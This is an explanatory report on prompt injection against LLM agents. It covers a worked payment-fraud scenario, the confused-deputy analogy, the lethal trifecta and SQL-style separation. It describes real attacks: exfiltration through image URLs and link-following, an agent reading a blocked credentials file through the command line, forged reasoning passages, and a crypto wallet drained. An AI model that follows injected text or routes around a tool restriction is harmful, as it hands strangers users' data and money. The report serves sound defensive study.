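# Prompt injection: why applications built on fallible language models are hard to make secure

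## What is prompt injection, and what would a secure process be?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. The attacker writes text that the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a job application. That text makes the model do something that the attacker wants and that the software's user or developer did not ask for. The problem became public in 2022. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks for developers, put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement. Based on recorded incidents alone, prompt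 injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams' hard work to prevent attacks. That is plausible, but there would also be few recorded incidents if attackers had not yet tried.

### How an application uses a language model

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It predicts the next token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to answer. Training has already fixed the model's general abilities and tendencies, so a developer has to specify the task in the prompt.

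An LLM-integrated application is software that sends text to a large language model (LLM) and uses the output. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple one that screens job applicants. The application holds an instruction, roughly "does this applicant have three years' experience with this tool, yes or no?", and fetches data, in this case the text of a CV. It adds the data to the end of the instruction and sends the result to the model. If *s* is the instruction, *x* the data and *f* the model, the hiring manager sees *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*), where ⊕ means joining two strings end to end.

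Many applications also act on the model's output. The developer lists operations in the prompt, such as sending an email or transferring money, and gives the format for requesting them. The model only produces text, so it requests an operation by writing in that format. Ordinary software around the model carries out this request, known as a tool call, and adds the result to the prompt. An application is called an agent if the model chooses a series of these actions by itself.

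Suppose a company's accounts department uses an agent of this kind. The assistant can read the suppliers' mailbox, look up invoices and schedule payments from the company's bank account. One morning a clerk asks it to go through the new supplier emails and schedule whatever is due. The model answers with a tool call for the unread emails, and the software fetches them and appends their text. When the model comes to decide what to pay, the prompt contains the following, from top to bottom:

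| Role tag | Who wrote the text | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| System | The developer | The assistant's job, the tools it may call, and a rule to pay only invoices that are due |
| User | The clerk | The request to deal with this morning's supplier emails |
| Model | The model | A tool call for the unread emails |
| Tool | A regular supplier | An invoice with an amount and a due date |
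| Tool | A stranger | An email in the style of another supplier, with a passage meant to send that supplier's next payment to a different bank account |

The role tag is a marker in the prompt that shows whose text follows. OpenAI (2024) specified in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, that the application always sets the role and the model never generates it. So the stranger cannot choose the tag on the email. But the tag records the route a text took, so it cannot distinguish the honest supplier from the stranger, who used the same route. Nor does the user tag reliably mark the user's own words, because OpenAI described it as covering input from end users or, alternatively, as "a catch-all for data" that the developer wants the model to have.

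Developers want models to weigh text by its source. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command", in which every instruction has an authority level and the higher-level instruction takes priority when two conflict. This ranking is itself an instruction from OpenAI, so it works only to the extent that the model follows it.

### From a typed trick to a remote attack

The attack succeeds if the model's next output is a tool call that schedules the payment to the stranger's account. The software pays because the request is well-formed and comes from a component that has permission to make it, so the stranger doesn't need to steal a password or break into a server.

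Liu and colleagues define this formally. The user has a target task, which consists of an instruction *s* and data *x*. The attacker has an injected task, with its own instruction and data, and works these into the target data to produce a doctored version, *x̃*. The application then computes *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*) as usual, but the response now belongs to the attacker's task. In their threat model the attacker needs only control over the data, and cannot alter the developer's instruction or tamper with the model, and does not know the application's internal details. The definition requires the application to accomplish the injected task *instead of* the target task, which suits a yes-or-no CV screen but fits agents badly. The accounts assistant could pay every genuine invoice correctly and also make the stranger's payment, which would give the clerk less reason to check.

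The people who discovered the weakness typed the attacks into a model themselves. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits the report to Jon Cefalu. The public learned of it that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. Goodside had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an order to ignore the request and return a silly phrase. GPT-3 returned the phrase, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model.

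A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Willison thought it was more than a curiosity because developers were already building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions to whatever the user typed. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) complained that he knew how to beat the older exploits but had no reliable way to beat this one, and he wanted to be confident of securing such software before shipping any.

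Goodside's examples were direct prompt injection, in which the attacker overrides the developer's instructions by typing text into the application. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can also place instructions in content that the application fetches for somebody else, which they called indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it on test applications of their own and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat had a sidebar in Microsoft's browser that could read the open page, and they found that instructions on a page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

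An attacker can leave such text on a website and wait for a search to retrieve it, or email it directly to an assistant that reads the mail. Greshake and colleagues also observed that the attacker may not have to spell out the steps, because the model could work out how to reach a stated goal. They based this on a qualitative reading of their demonstrations and did not measure how often it happened. They compared a model that processes retrieved text to a computer that runs code from any source.

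In indirect prompt injection, the attacker only needs to place content somewhere in the agent's information environment, such as a web page, document, database record or email, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). The attacker doesn't need access to the channel between user and agent. For example, an attacker could email an agent that processes invoices, because an accounts department gives its invoice address to anyone who might send one. *Understanding prompt injections*, OpenAI's explanation for the public, describes only indirect cases, in which a third party misleads the model.

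### The difference from jailbreaking

Jailbreaking is an attempt, typically by the user, to get past a model's safety rules and obtain content that its developer prohibits. A clerk who coaxes the accounts assistant into explaining how to forge an invoice has jailbroken it. If a stranger's email causes the assistant to redirect a payment, that is prompt injection, and the victim is the clerk's employer. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) likewise distinguishes the two by who attacks and for what purpose. In a March 2024 post, Willison offered a test based on how the software works, under which an attack is not prompt injection unless trusted text is joined to untrusted text.

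The terms are not always used this way. OWASP's *LLM01*, an entry in an earlier version of its list, gives "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology filed jailbreaking under direct injection in a report on attacks against machine learning, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. Direct injection and jailbreaking are easy to confuse because in both cases the person typing the text is working against the developer. Their aims differ, however. Direct injection tries to take over the application's task or extract its hidden instructions, while jailbreaking tries to produce forbidden content. The two can also work together. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that an injection that hijacks an agent may then cause unsafe use of its tools.

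The distinction matters to anyone buying protection. A filter trained on jailbreaking attempts looks for forbidden kinds of request. Willison's counterexample is an email asking an assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. It contains nothing a safety filter would flag. A notice of new bank details is just as ordinary, since suppliers do change banks, and a fraudulent notice can read the same as an honest one.

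### What a secure process would guarantee

Willison wrote in the same post that the owner of an assistant that reads email needs to be "100% certain" that it will act on the owner's instructions and not on instructions that arrive in the mail. That is a requirement on the model. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, focuses instead on how much the application trusts the model's output. It attributes prompt injection to developers combining their instructions with untrusted content and then treating the response "as if there were a robust boundary" between the two. An accounts department that accepts this can ask what it can still guarantee when the assistant is fooled, as well as whether the assistant will be fooled.

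Here, a secure process is a procedure that keeps a stated guarantee for every input, including hostile ones, even when some of its parts err. For the accounts department, the guarantee could be that *no payment goes to an unverified account*. The email's author must not be able to decide what "verified" means, so an account counts as verified once an employee has confirmed it with the supplier on a telephone number the company already held. Let *V* be the set of verified accounts and *P* the whole process, meaning the model, the software around it and any people involved. The guarantee is then that for every possible input *x*, every payment *P* makes when given *x* goes to an account in *V*.

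The guarantee differs from a statement about averages, such as "the assistant handles 99.9% of the department's ordinary mail correctly." Testing the assistant on a sample of past mail can support that figure, but it cannot establish the guarantee, which covers every possible email. The figure describes only the kind of email that suppliers normally send, whereas an attacker writes their own and will look for the kind that the assistant gets wrong. A single email that gets the assistant to send money to an account outside *V* refutes the guarantee but barely changes the average.

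Ordinary software often comes with guarantees that hold for every input. For example, international bank account numbers contain two check digits, which a program can test against the rest of the number. A payment form that runs this test and rejects failures will reject every number with wrong check digits, whatever the sender writes in the accompanying message. This guarantee is limited, since a fraudster's own account number also has valid check digits.

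The guarantee about payments is limited too. It covers only where the money ends up, so it still holds if a deceived model requests a payment to the stranger but the payment is never sent. The assistant could also pay a verified supplier twice, or email one supplier's prices to another, without violating the guarantee, so each of those harms needs its own rule. A process that never pays anyone would satisfy the guarantee as well. A secure process is therefore worth having only if it also has utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks it still completes.

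Much current advice has a more modest goal. OpenAI warns users against very broad requests, such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. The clerk's request in the example is almost as broad. The advice is sensible, but OpenAI says only that it makes attacks harder and concedes that it may not prevent every one. OWASP, in its 2026 list as Infosecurity Magazine summarises it, instead advises designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach.

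The accounts department therefore has a model that reads invoices well and nearly always does what the clerk meant, but will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions. If only the model's judgement prevents a stranger's email from causing a payment, the guarantee fails whenever that judgement is wrong. The question is whether a process can keep its guarantee every time when one of its components is only usually right, and how much useful work that component could still do.

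## What can an attacker gain, and what has happened in real products?

An attacker who controls what the model writes can do anything that the application lets the model request. David C says the potential damage is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the application's tools. An attacker can do little damage through an application that can only summarise web pages, but one who controls the accounts assistant's output can look up invoices, send email and schedule payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* quotes a blog post by Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint: "The impact scales with AI privilege". A component's privilege is what it is permitted to read or do.

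### The confused deputy

Security engineers met this problem long before language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something the machine can execute, and could name a file where it would write debugging output. The compiler also kept a file of statistics about how people used the programming language. That file was in a system directory called SYSX, so the engineers gave the compiler permission to write to files there.

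Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX and opened it. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging output. A confused deputy is a component, like this compiler, that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

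Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse any file in SYSX, but some people might have a legitimate reason to send output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler for each new one. The engineers added a way for the compiler to declare whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. That handled the billing file, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only things that needed protection. Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources and could not keep them apart.

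Hardy proposed using capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a file and also carries permission to use it. Instead of a file name, which anyone can type, the customer gives the compiler a capability for a file the customer is allowed to write to. A customer without access to the billing file has no capability for that file to give. The compiler holds a separate capability for the statistics file and uses it only for statistics. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, also called *The Confused Deputy*, show how this works with ordinary operating-system tools. The program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file with its own limited permissions and passes the open file to the compiler. If the launcher isn't allowed to open the billing file, the attack fails before the compiler writes anything.

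The stranger who emails the accounts department is in the same position as Tymshare's customer. The stranger has no authority over the company's bank account, but the assistant does, and the email supplies an account number much as the customer supplied a file name. Hardy's solution is harder to apply here. The compiler's programmers could decide in advance which capability each line of code would use, but a language model doesn't have separate lines of code for the clerk's instructions and the stranger's. It reads both in one prompt and produces one tool call, which may depend on either.

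This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The label describes the model, so it doesn't rule out applying Hardy's cure in the surrounding software, which could refuse to pay an unverified account even when the model requests the payment.

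Coding agents, which write and test software, offer a close modern parallel to the compiler. Another team's program can legitimately report its errors to the agent, but it has no authority over the files on the agent's machine. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, put instructions into such error reports and tested five models. The attack succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials. It also worked on commercial products at lower rates, with 61.3% for OpenAI's Codex and 58.7% for Anthropic's Claude Code.

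They also delivered the same text to the agent by different routes. GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, carried out the attacker's action in 8.9% of trials when the text was in a static file, and in 93.3% when it came back as an error message after something the agent had just done. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2% and 97.8%. The agent needs error messages to do its job and routinely acts on them. An accounts assistant treats invoices the same way, so the stranger would have a better chance with text that looks like the expected next step in paying one.

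### The lethal trifecta

Much of what attackers can gain is information. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He wrote this mainly for people who assemble their own agents from different suppliers' tools, since no vendor can check every combination.

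The accounts assistant has all three features. Suppose the stranger's email asks it to collect the prices each supplier charges and send them to an outside address. Removing any one feature stops this theft, even if the model is completely fooled. If the assistant cannot see invoices or other suppliers' mail, it has no prices to send. If outsiders' emails never reach the model, it never receives the request. If the assistant cannot send anything out, it may look up the prices and write them into a draft, but the draft never leaves the company.

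Channels through which stolen data can leave are easy to overlook. Willison notes that any web request can carry data out, including one that loads an image or follows a link the user clicks. For example, an attacker can induce the model to include in its answer an image whose web address contains the stolen prices. When the clerk's screen tries to load the image, the attacker's server records the address. Even a bank transfer can carry data out of an accounts department, because the recipient can read its reference line.

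In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison argues that the only reliable way to prevent this kind of theft is to remove one of the three, and that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. OpenAI did roughly this with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that became available in June 2026 and limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI says that injected text can still reach the model and affect the accuracy of its answers.

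An attacker needs less to cause a wrong payment than to steal data, because the assistant only has to read untrusted content and have permission to pay. Suppose the company stops the assistant from sending email or loading images, shows it only the message it is working on, and has ordinary software fill in the reference line on every transfer. Transfers can then no longer carry stolen text, but a stranger's email can still supply a new account number, and the assistant can schedule a payment to it. Keeping outsiders' emails away from the model would prevent this as well, but an assistant that cannot read suppliers' emails is of little use to an accounts department. An agent that can delete files or change records has the same problem. Willison's rule works as claimed against data theft, but a company that follows it fully can still send money to a fraudster.

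### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

Willison's 2025 post lists fourteen earlier cases in which researchers reported flaws in working products that allowed data theft through prompt injection. They run from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025, and include products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which protected the data but left the models as vulnerable to injected instructions as before.

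**Salesforce, September 2025.** Salesforce sells software for keeping track of customers, and its Agentforce product adds an agent. Many companies put a Salesforce form on their website for people who want to hear from the sales team. Researchers at Noma Security typed instructions into the form's description field. The text sat in the customer database until an employee asked the agent about that enquiry. The agent answered the question and also followed the instructions, which told it to look up other potential customers' email addresses and put them in an image's URL.

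This was harmful because the agent had access to the customer database and permission to display images. Salesforce had restricted images to a list of trusted domains, but one domain on the list had expired. The researchers registered it for about five dollars and received the data, according to an article published by O'Reilly. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, a running log of such cases, that Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted domains.

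**Google Antigravity, November 2025.** Antigravity is a programming tool built around Google's Gemini models. The security company PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page that posed as a technical guide. When the agent read the page, it began collecting passwords for the user's cloud account. Antigravity's file-reading tool blocked access to the file that held them, so the model printed the file from the command line, which had no such restriction. It then sent the contents out through a browser tool. That tool could visit only approved domains, but one of them lets anybody set up a page and record the requests it receives. Google listed data theft by this route as a known issue that it was working to fix.

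**Claude, July 2026.** Anthropic's Claude remembers facts about its users and can open web pages, so it has access to private data and a possible way to send that data out. To prevent leaks, Anthropic used ordinary software to limit the page-opening tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and nothing the model was told could change that limit. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a website that told AI assistants to identify their user by browsing an alphabetical directory one letter at a time. Each link added a letter, so the sequence of visits spelled out the answer. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the flaw internally, removed the tool's ability to follow links from the pages it fetched.

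The restriction on Claude and Salesforce's list of trusted domains both worked as written. Each company's mistake was to allow an exception that an attacker could use, not to rely on the model's judgement at that point. Once someone noticed the exception, the company could remove it. That makes such flaws easier to repair than a model's tendency to follow instructions, though there may be other exceptions that no one has found.

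Some attacks on agents involve no injected text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported four pieces of research from about ten days in July 2026 and described them as sharing one flaw. In one of them, Manifold Security showed that any other extension in a user's browser could make the Claude for Chrome extension read the user's email, documents and calendar. Claude for Chrome waited for a click before running one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that a person had clicked, and six lines of code could forge the click. This is an example of Hardy's confused deputy problem in ordinary software. Checking that clicks are genuine would stop the forgery, but there is no comparable check for which sentences in an email a model should follow.

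### What criminals have done so far

There is much less evidence of criminal use. In May 2026 the security company Darktrace wrote in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* that there were only a handful of confirmed victims. Proofpoint, which tracks email fraud, attributes the vast majority of reports to research and speculation in *Notes from Underground*. It suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

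In 2026, Google looked for injections on the public web using an archive of monthly snapshots, each covering two to three billion pages. Its researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, had Gemini judge whether the text looked out of place, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete the reader's files, but these were crude and often looked like experiments. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute number, so the increase could amount to a modest number of pages. The search also left out most social media and would have missed any attacker who avoided the usual phrases.

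Some of these pages target agents that can make payments. In July 2026 Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a website that posed as software documentation. Hidden text told agents that they could resolve an error by buying a three-dollar licence key, and included a card payment link and a cryptocurrency address. Zscaler built a test agent that had a payment tool and no spending limit, but no real money, and tried it with 26 models. Four of them paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

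It is not known whether any agent outside the test has paid. The cryptocurrency address had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested. The site also showed its demand to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size could have come from a person. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media, in *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, that the site may request small sums to stay below fraud alerts and agents' spending limits. An accounts department that reviews only large payments would miss such sums.

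At least one prompt injection attack has led to a substantial theft. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, had automatically created a wallet for that account, and according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, nobody at xAI administered it. The wallet was controlled entirely through posts from Grok's account. In May 2026 an attacker gave the wallet a digital collectible, which unlocked Bankr's transfer tools, and then used a coded message to get Grok to authorise a transfer. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, says the message was in Morse code and puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr said about 80% of the money was returned and the rest was in dispute.

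The theft resembles the payment that the accounts department fears, except that the attacker wrote to the agents in public and did not have to plant anything for them to find. Bankr's software accepted Grok's words as the wallet owner's instructions, even though a stranger could influence what Grok wrote. The gift made matters worse by letting the stranger increase the deputy's privileges before misusing them.

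More attempts may follow, because criminals can now buy the tools. Proofpoint found sellers on underground forums offering programs that hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The calendar version needs the least help from its victim, because the invitation can appear in a calendar before anyone accepts it, and an agent that summarises the day's meetings will read it. Proofpoint calls these tools experimental and doubts that an agent would process some of the hidden PDF text as the sellers intend.

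Businesses have also begun to inject prompts. In early December 2026 a developer reported that the Chinese provider Alibaba Cloud had answered an AI agent's routine queries with a long block of instructions. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company asked the agent for the computer's login name, the address of the project's code, and the agent's own instructions and permitted tools, none of which the queries required. Alibaba Cloud said that it was trying to identify automated abuse and would stop sending such prompts. The developer did not supply the information, and there is no sign that anyone else did. The developer's checks indicated that the replies came from Alibaba Cloud's real service over a properly authenticated connection, so a rule of trusting only known suppliers would have let the instructions through.

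## Why can a language model not keep instructions apart from data as a database does?

Closing the routes by which data can leave an application does not stop its model from following injected instructions. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, for every input, but their method relies on a step in how databases process queries that language models lack.

### How a database separates them

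Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the accounts department also runs an ordinary web page, with no AI in it, where suppliers type an invoice number to see whether the company has paid. The program behind the page holds the first part of an SQL command, adds whatever the supplier typed, and closes the quotation marks. A supplier who types 4417 produces this command:

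```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = '4417'
```

Before the database runs a command, its parser works out the grammatical structure. Here the parser finds a table to search, a condition that each row must meet and, between the quotation marks, a value to compare with. Now suppose a stranger types `4417' OR 'a'='a` into the same box. The program joins the strings as before:

```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = '4417' OR 'a'='a'
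```

The stranger's first quotation mark ends the value early, so the parser reads `OR` as part of the command. Since "a" always equals "a", every row meets the condition, and the page shows the stranger every supplier's invoices. The parser has applied the rules of SQL correctly, but it received a single string with nothing in it to show which part the programmer wrote and which part the stranger wrote.

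The cure is a parameterised query, in which the programmer puts a placeholder where the value will go:

```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ?
```

The program sends this command and the supplier's input separately. The parser works out the structure from the command alone, which has one table, one condition and one empty slot. The database then puts the input into the slot as a value, without parsing it as SQL. If the stranger types the same text as before, the database looks for an invoice whose number is that entire string, quotation marks included, and finds none.

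A secure process needs this kind of guarantee. Whatever anyone types, the command keeps the structure the programmer gave it, so nobody has to predict what an attack will look like. But the guarantee covers only the structure, so a stranger who types another supplier's invoice number will still see that invoice unless the program also checks who is asking.

Engineers have dealt with related problems by separating instructions from data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recalls that in the 1960s people could make free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone, because the network carried its control signals on the same line as voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the weakness remained until a new system, which became standard in the 1980s, moved the control signals to a separate channel. Modern processors can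 likewise mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so that data from outside cannot run as a program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) cites this as a precedent for AI agents, but notes that attackers found advanced techniques to get around it.

A fix protects only the software that adopts it. According to David C, people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010 because few of the websites that had come to depend on SQL had dealt with the risk. Nobody has an equivalent fix for language models. David C attributes this to a model having no separate categories of instruction and data: "there is only ever 'next token'".

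### What happens to the text inside a model

The model first splits the prompt into tokens and looks up an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several thousand long, that represents the token in all later calculations. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a conventional model has only one embedding per token. The word "pay" therefore starts out as the same numbers in the clerk's request and in the stranger's email.

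The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads update every token's numbers with information from the tokens before it. To update one token, a head computes a query *q* for that token, and a key *k*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ for each token *j* it can draw on. The weight it gives to token *j* is

*a*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the query. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ. When the accounts assistant is about to write a tool call, this sum runs over the developer's rules, the clerk's request, the honest invoice and the stranger's email. The formula has no term for who wrote token *j*. A token from the email gets a large weight if its key matches the query well, and after a few layers the numbers at each position already blend information from several authors.

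The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the numbers at the last position. It produces the account number in a payment request the same way it produces the words of a summary. Unlike the database's parser, the model never fixes the structure of its action before the email's text can influence it.

Role tags give the model some information about where text came from. Penman (2026) explains in *Semantic Overlays* that nobody can forge the special tokens that mark roles, because the software that splits text into tokens keeps them out of message contents. But these tokens mark only where a turn begins and ends, and everything between them is ordinary text. An application that reads email knows exactly which words came from the mailbox, but it can tell the model only by adding more tokens to the prompt.

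A tag is therefore just another token that attention combines with the rest. For the tool tag to make the model less likely to follow commands in an email several hundred tokens long, attention heads have to carry the tag's influence to the email's tokens, and later layers have to reduce the effect of any commands there. How well this works depends on training. Developers can strengthen the effect of the tags by training a model to rank instructions by role, but the effect is still learned. A database needs no training to keep a placeholder's contents separate from instructions, because its code never parses those contents as part of the query.

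### How models infer who is speaking

So a model has at least two kinds of evidence about who wrote a passage: the tag and the writing itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell investigated which influences the model more in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from the numbers inside a model.

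To build a probe for roles, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text and placed each one under five different tags: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and the model's answer. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probe could tell them apart only by how the tag had changed the model's internal numbers. A probe trained on real conversations could have learned to recognise writing styles and ignore the tags, because users tend to ask questions and models tend to explain things. For any token, their trained probe gives a probability for each of the five roles.

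Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. OpenAI lets anyone download this model, which writes out its reasoning in a distinctive, clipped style before it answers. They ran the same conversation three times, changing only the tags.

| Tags on the conversation | Average probability that the reasoning passages were the model's own reasoning |
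|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

In the third run, the probe gave the reasoning passages only a 2% probability of being user text, although they were tagged as user text. The probe had learned only the effects of tags, but it responded just as strongly to style. This suggests that tags and style affect the same internal feature and that style overrides tags when the two conflict.

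For an assistant that reads email, the conflict between user and tool tags is more relevant. Ye and colleagues put user messages from 200 real conversations under tool tags. In four models, the average probability that this was user text stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability that it was tool output never passed 20%. If the accounts assistant's model works the same way, an email that reads like a request from the clerk will mostly register as one.

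Tokens also registered less as system text the further they were from the start of the prompt, and inserting extra system tags made no difference. A payment rule at the end of a long list of instructions may therefore have less force than its system tag implies.

To test whether this confusion changes what models do, Ye and colleagues wrote passages that imitated a model's reasoning and concluded that a forbidden request was acceptable. They added these to 313 harmful requests, which makes this a test of jailbreaking as defined above. The attacks succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time after another model rephrased the passages to keep the argument and remove the characteristic style. Absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). In a smaller test, the same kind of imitation in a web page led agents to send out a secret file in 56% to 70% of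 attempts. Without the imitation, the injected command worked at most 2% of the time on all but one model.

Ye and colleagues also tested injections that did not imitate the model's reasoning. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send out a secret file. They surrounded the same command with 212 different framings, about a quarter of which claimed that the user had written it. Before the agent produced any output, they measured how strongly the command's tokens registered as user text. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores on this measure and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The framings that claimed to come from the user accounted for all of the top 5% of scores.

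This is good evidence that confusion about roles contributes to successful attacks, but weaker evidence for the paper's larger claim that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. A linear probe detects information only if the model stores it in a simple form, so the model might also record the true tag in a way the probe misses. Rephrasing or reframing a passage can also change more than its apparent author, although higher scores still went with more successful attacks after Ye and colleagues controlled for the role each framing claimed.

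The probes covered four downloadable models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest current systems. But Penman cites reports from 2026 that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 still sometimes confuse their own turns with the user's.

### Measuring separation

Researchers can also measure separation from a model's answers alone. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) treat a model as a function *g* with two inputs, an instruction *s* and data *d*, whose output is a probability distribution over possible answers. They take a further short instruction *x* and compare what happens when it is part of the data with what happens when it is part of the instruction:

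sep(*g*) = E[*D*(*g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*))]

*D* measures how much the two distributions differ, and E is an average over many combinations of *s*, *d* and *x*. A program that just joins its two inputs ends up with the same string in both cases, so it scores zero. A model that carries out *x* only when *x* is part of the instruction gives very different answers in the two cases, so it scores highly.

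Nobody can compute this exactly, because a model has too many possible answers. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose extra instructions that leave a clear trace when the model follows them. In one example, the model must judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the passage also contains a request for the name of a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the answer, the model has almost certainly carried out the request. Among the cases in which the word appears when the request is part of the instruction, the practical score is the share in which it does not appear when the request is in the data. Their test set, SEP, has 9,160 such items.

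The nine models they tested are now old. With no special precautions, GPT-4 scored 20.8%, and the others scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. Gemma-2B, a small model that often failed to carry out the request even when it should have, scored highest. Larger models did no better than smaller ones in the same family and often did worse. Zverev and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at doing two tasks at once, so they both judge the passage and answer the question about crows.

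Telling GPT-4 which text was data raised its score to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had helped to write the test, which may have favoured it. Further training raised the average for the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%. But it also reduced how often they carried out the extra request when it was a genuine instruction, from 67.8% to 50.0%.

The lowest scores probably exaggerate the problem, because Zverev and colleagues put the data in the user's turn, and developers train models to do what users ask. Newer models can still score badly. Penman measured 24.3% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from 2026, after correcting a scoring error in the test.

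A high SEP score would not mean that a model is secure either, because SEP averages over harmless requests that nobody designed to defeat the model. A parameterised query, by contrast, keeps its structure for every string, including those an attacker chooses.

### Building separation into the model

Language models normally give a token the same embedding whether it appears in an instruction or in data. ASIDE changes the embeddings of data tokens and leaves those of instructions as they are. It divides each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The application decides which tokens to rotate based on where they came from, so nothing in an email can change that decision.

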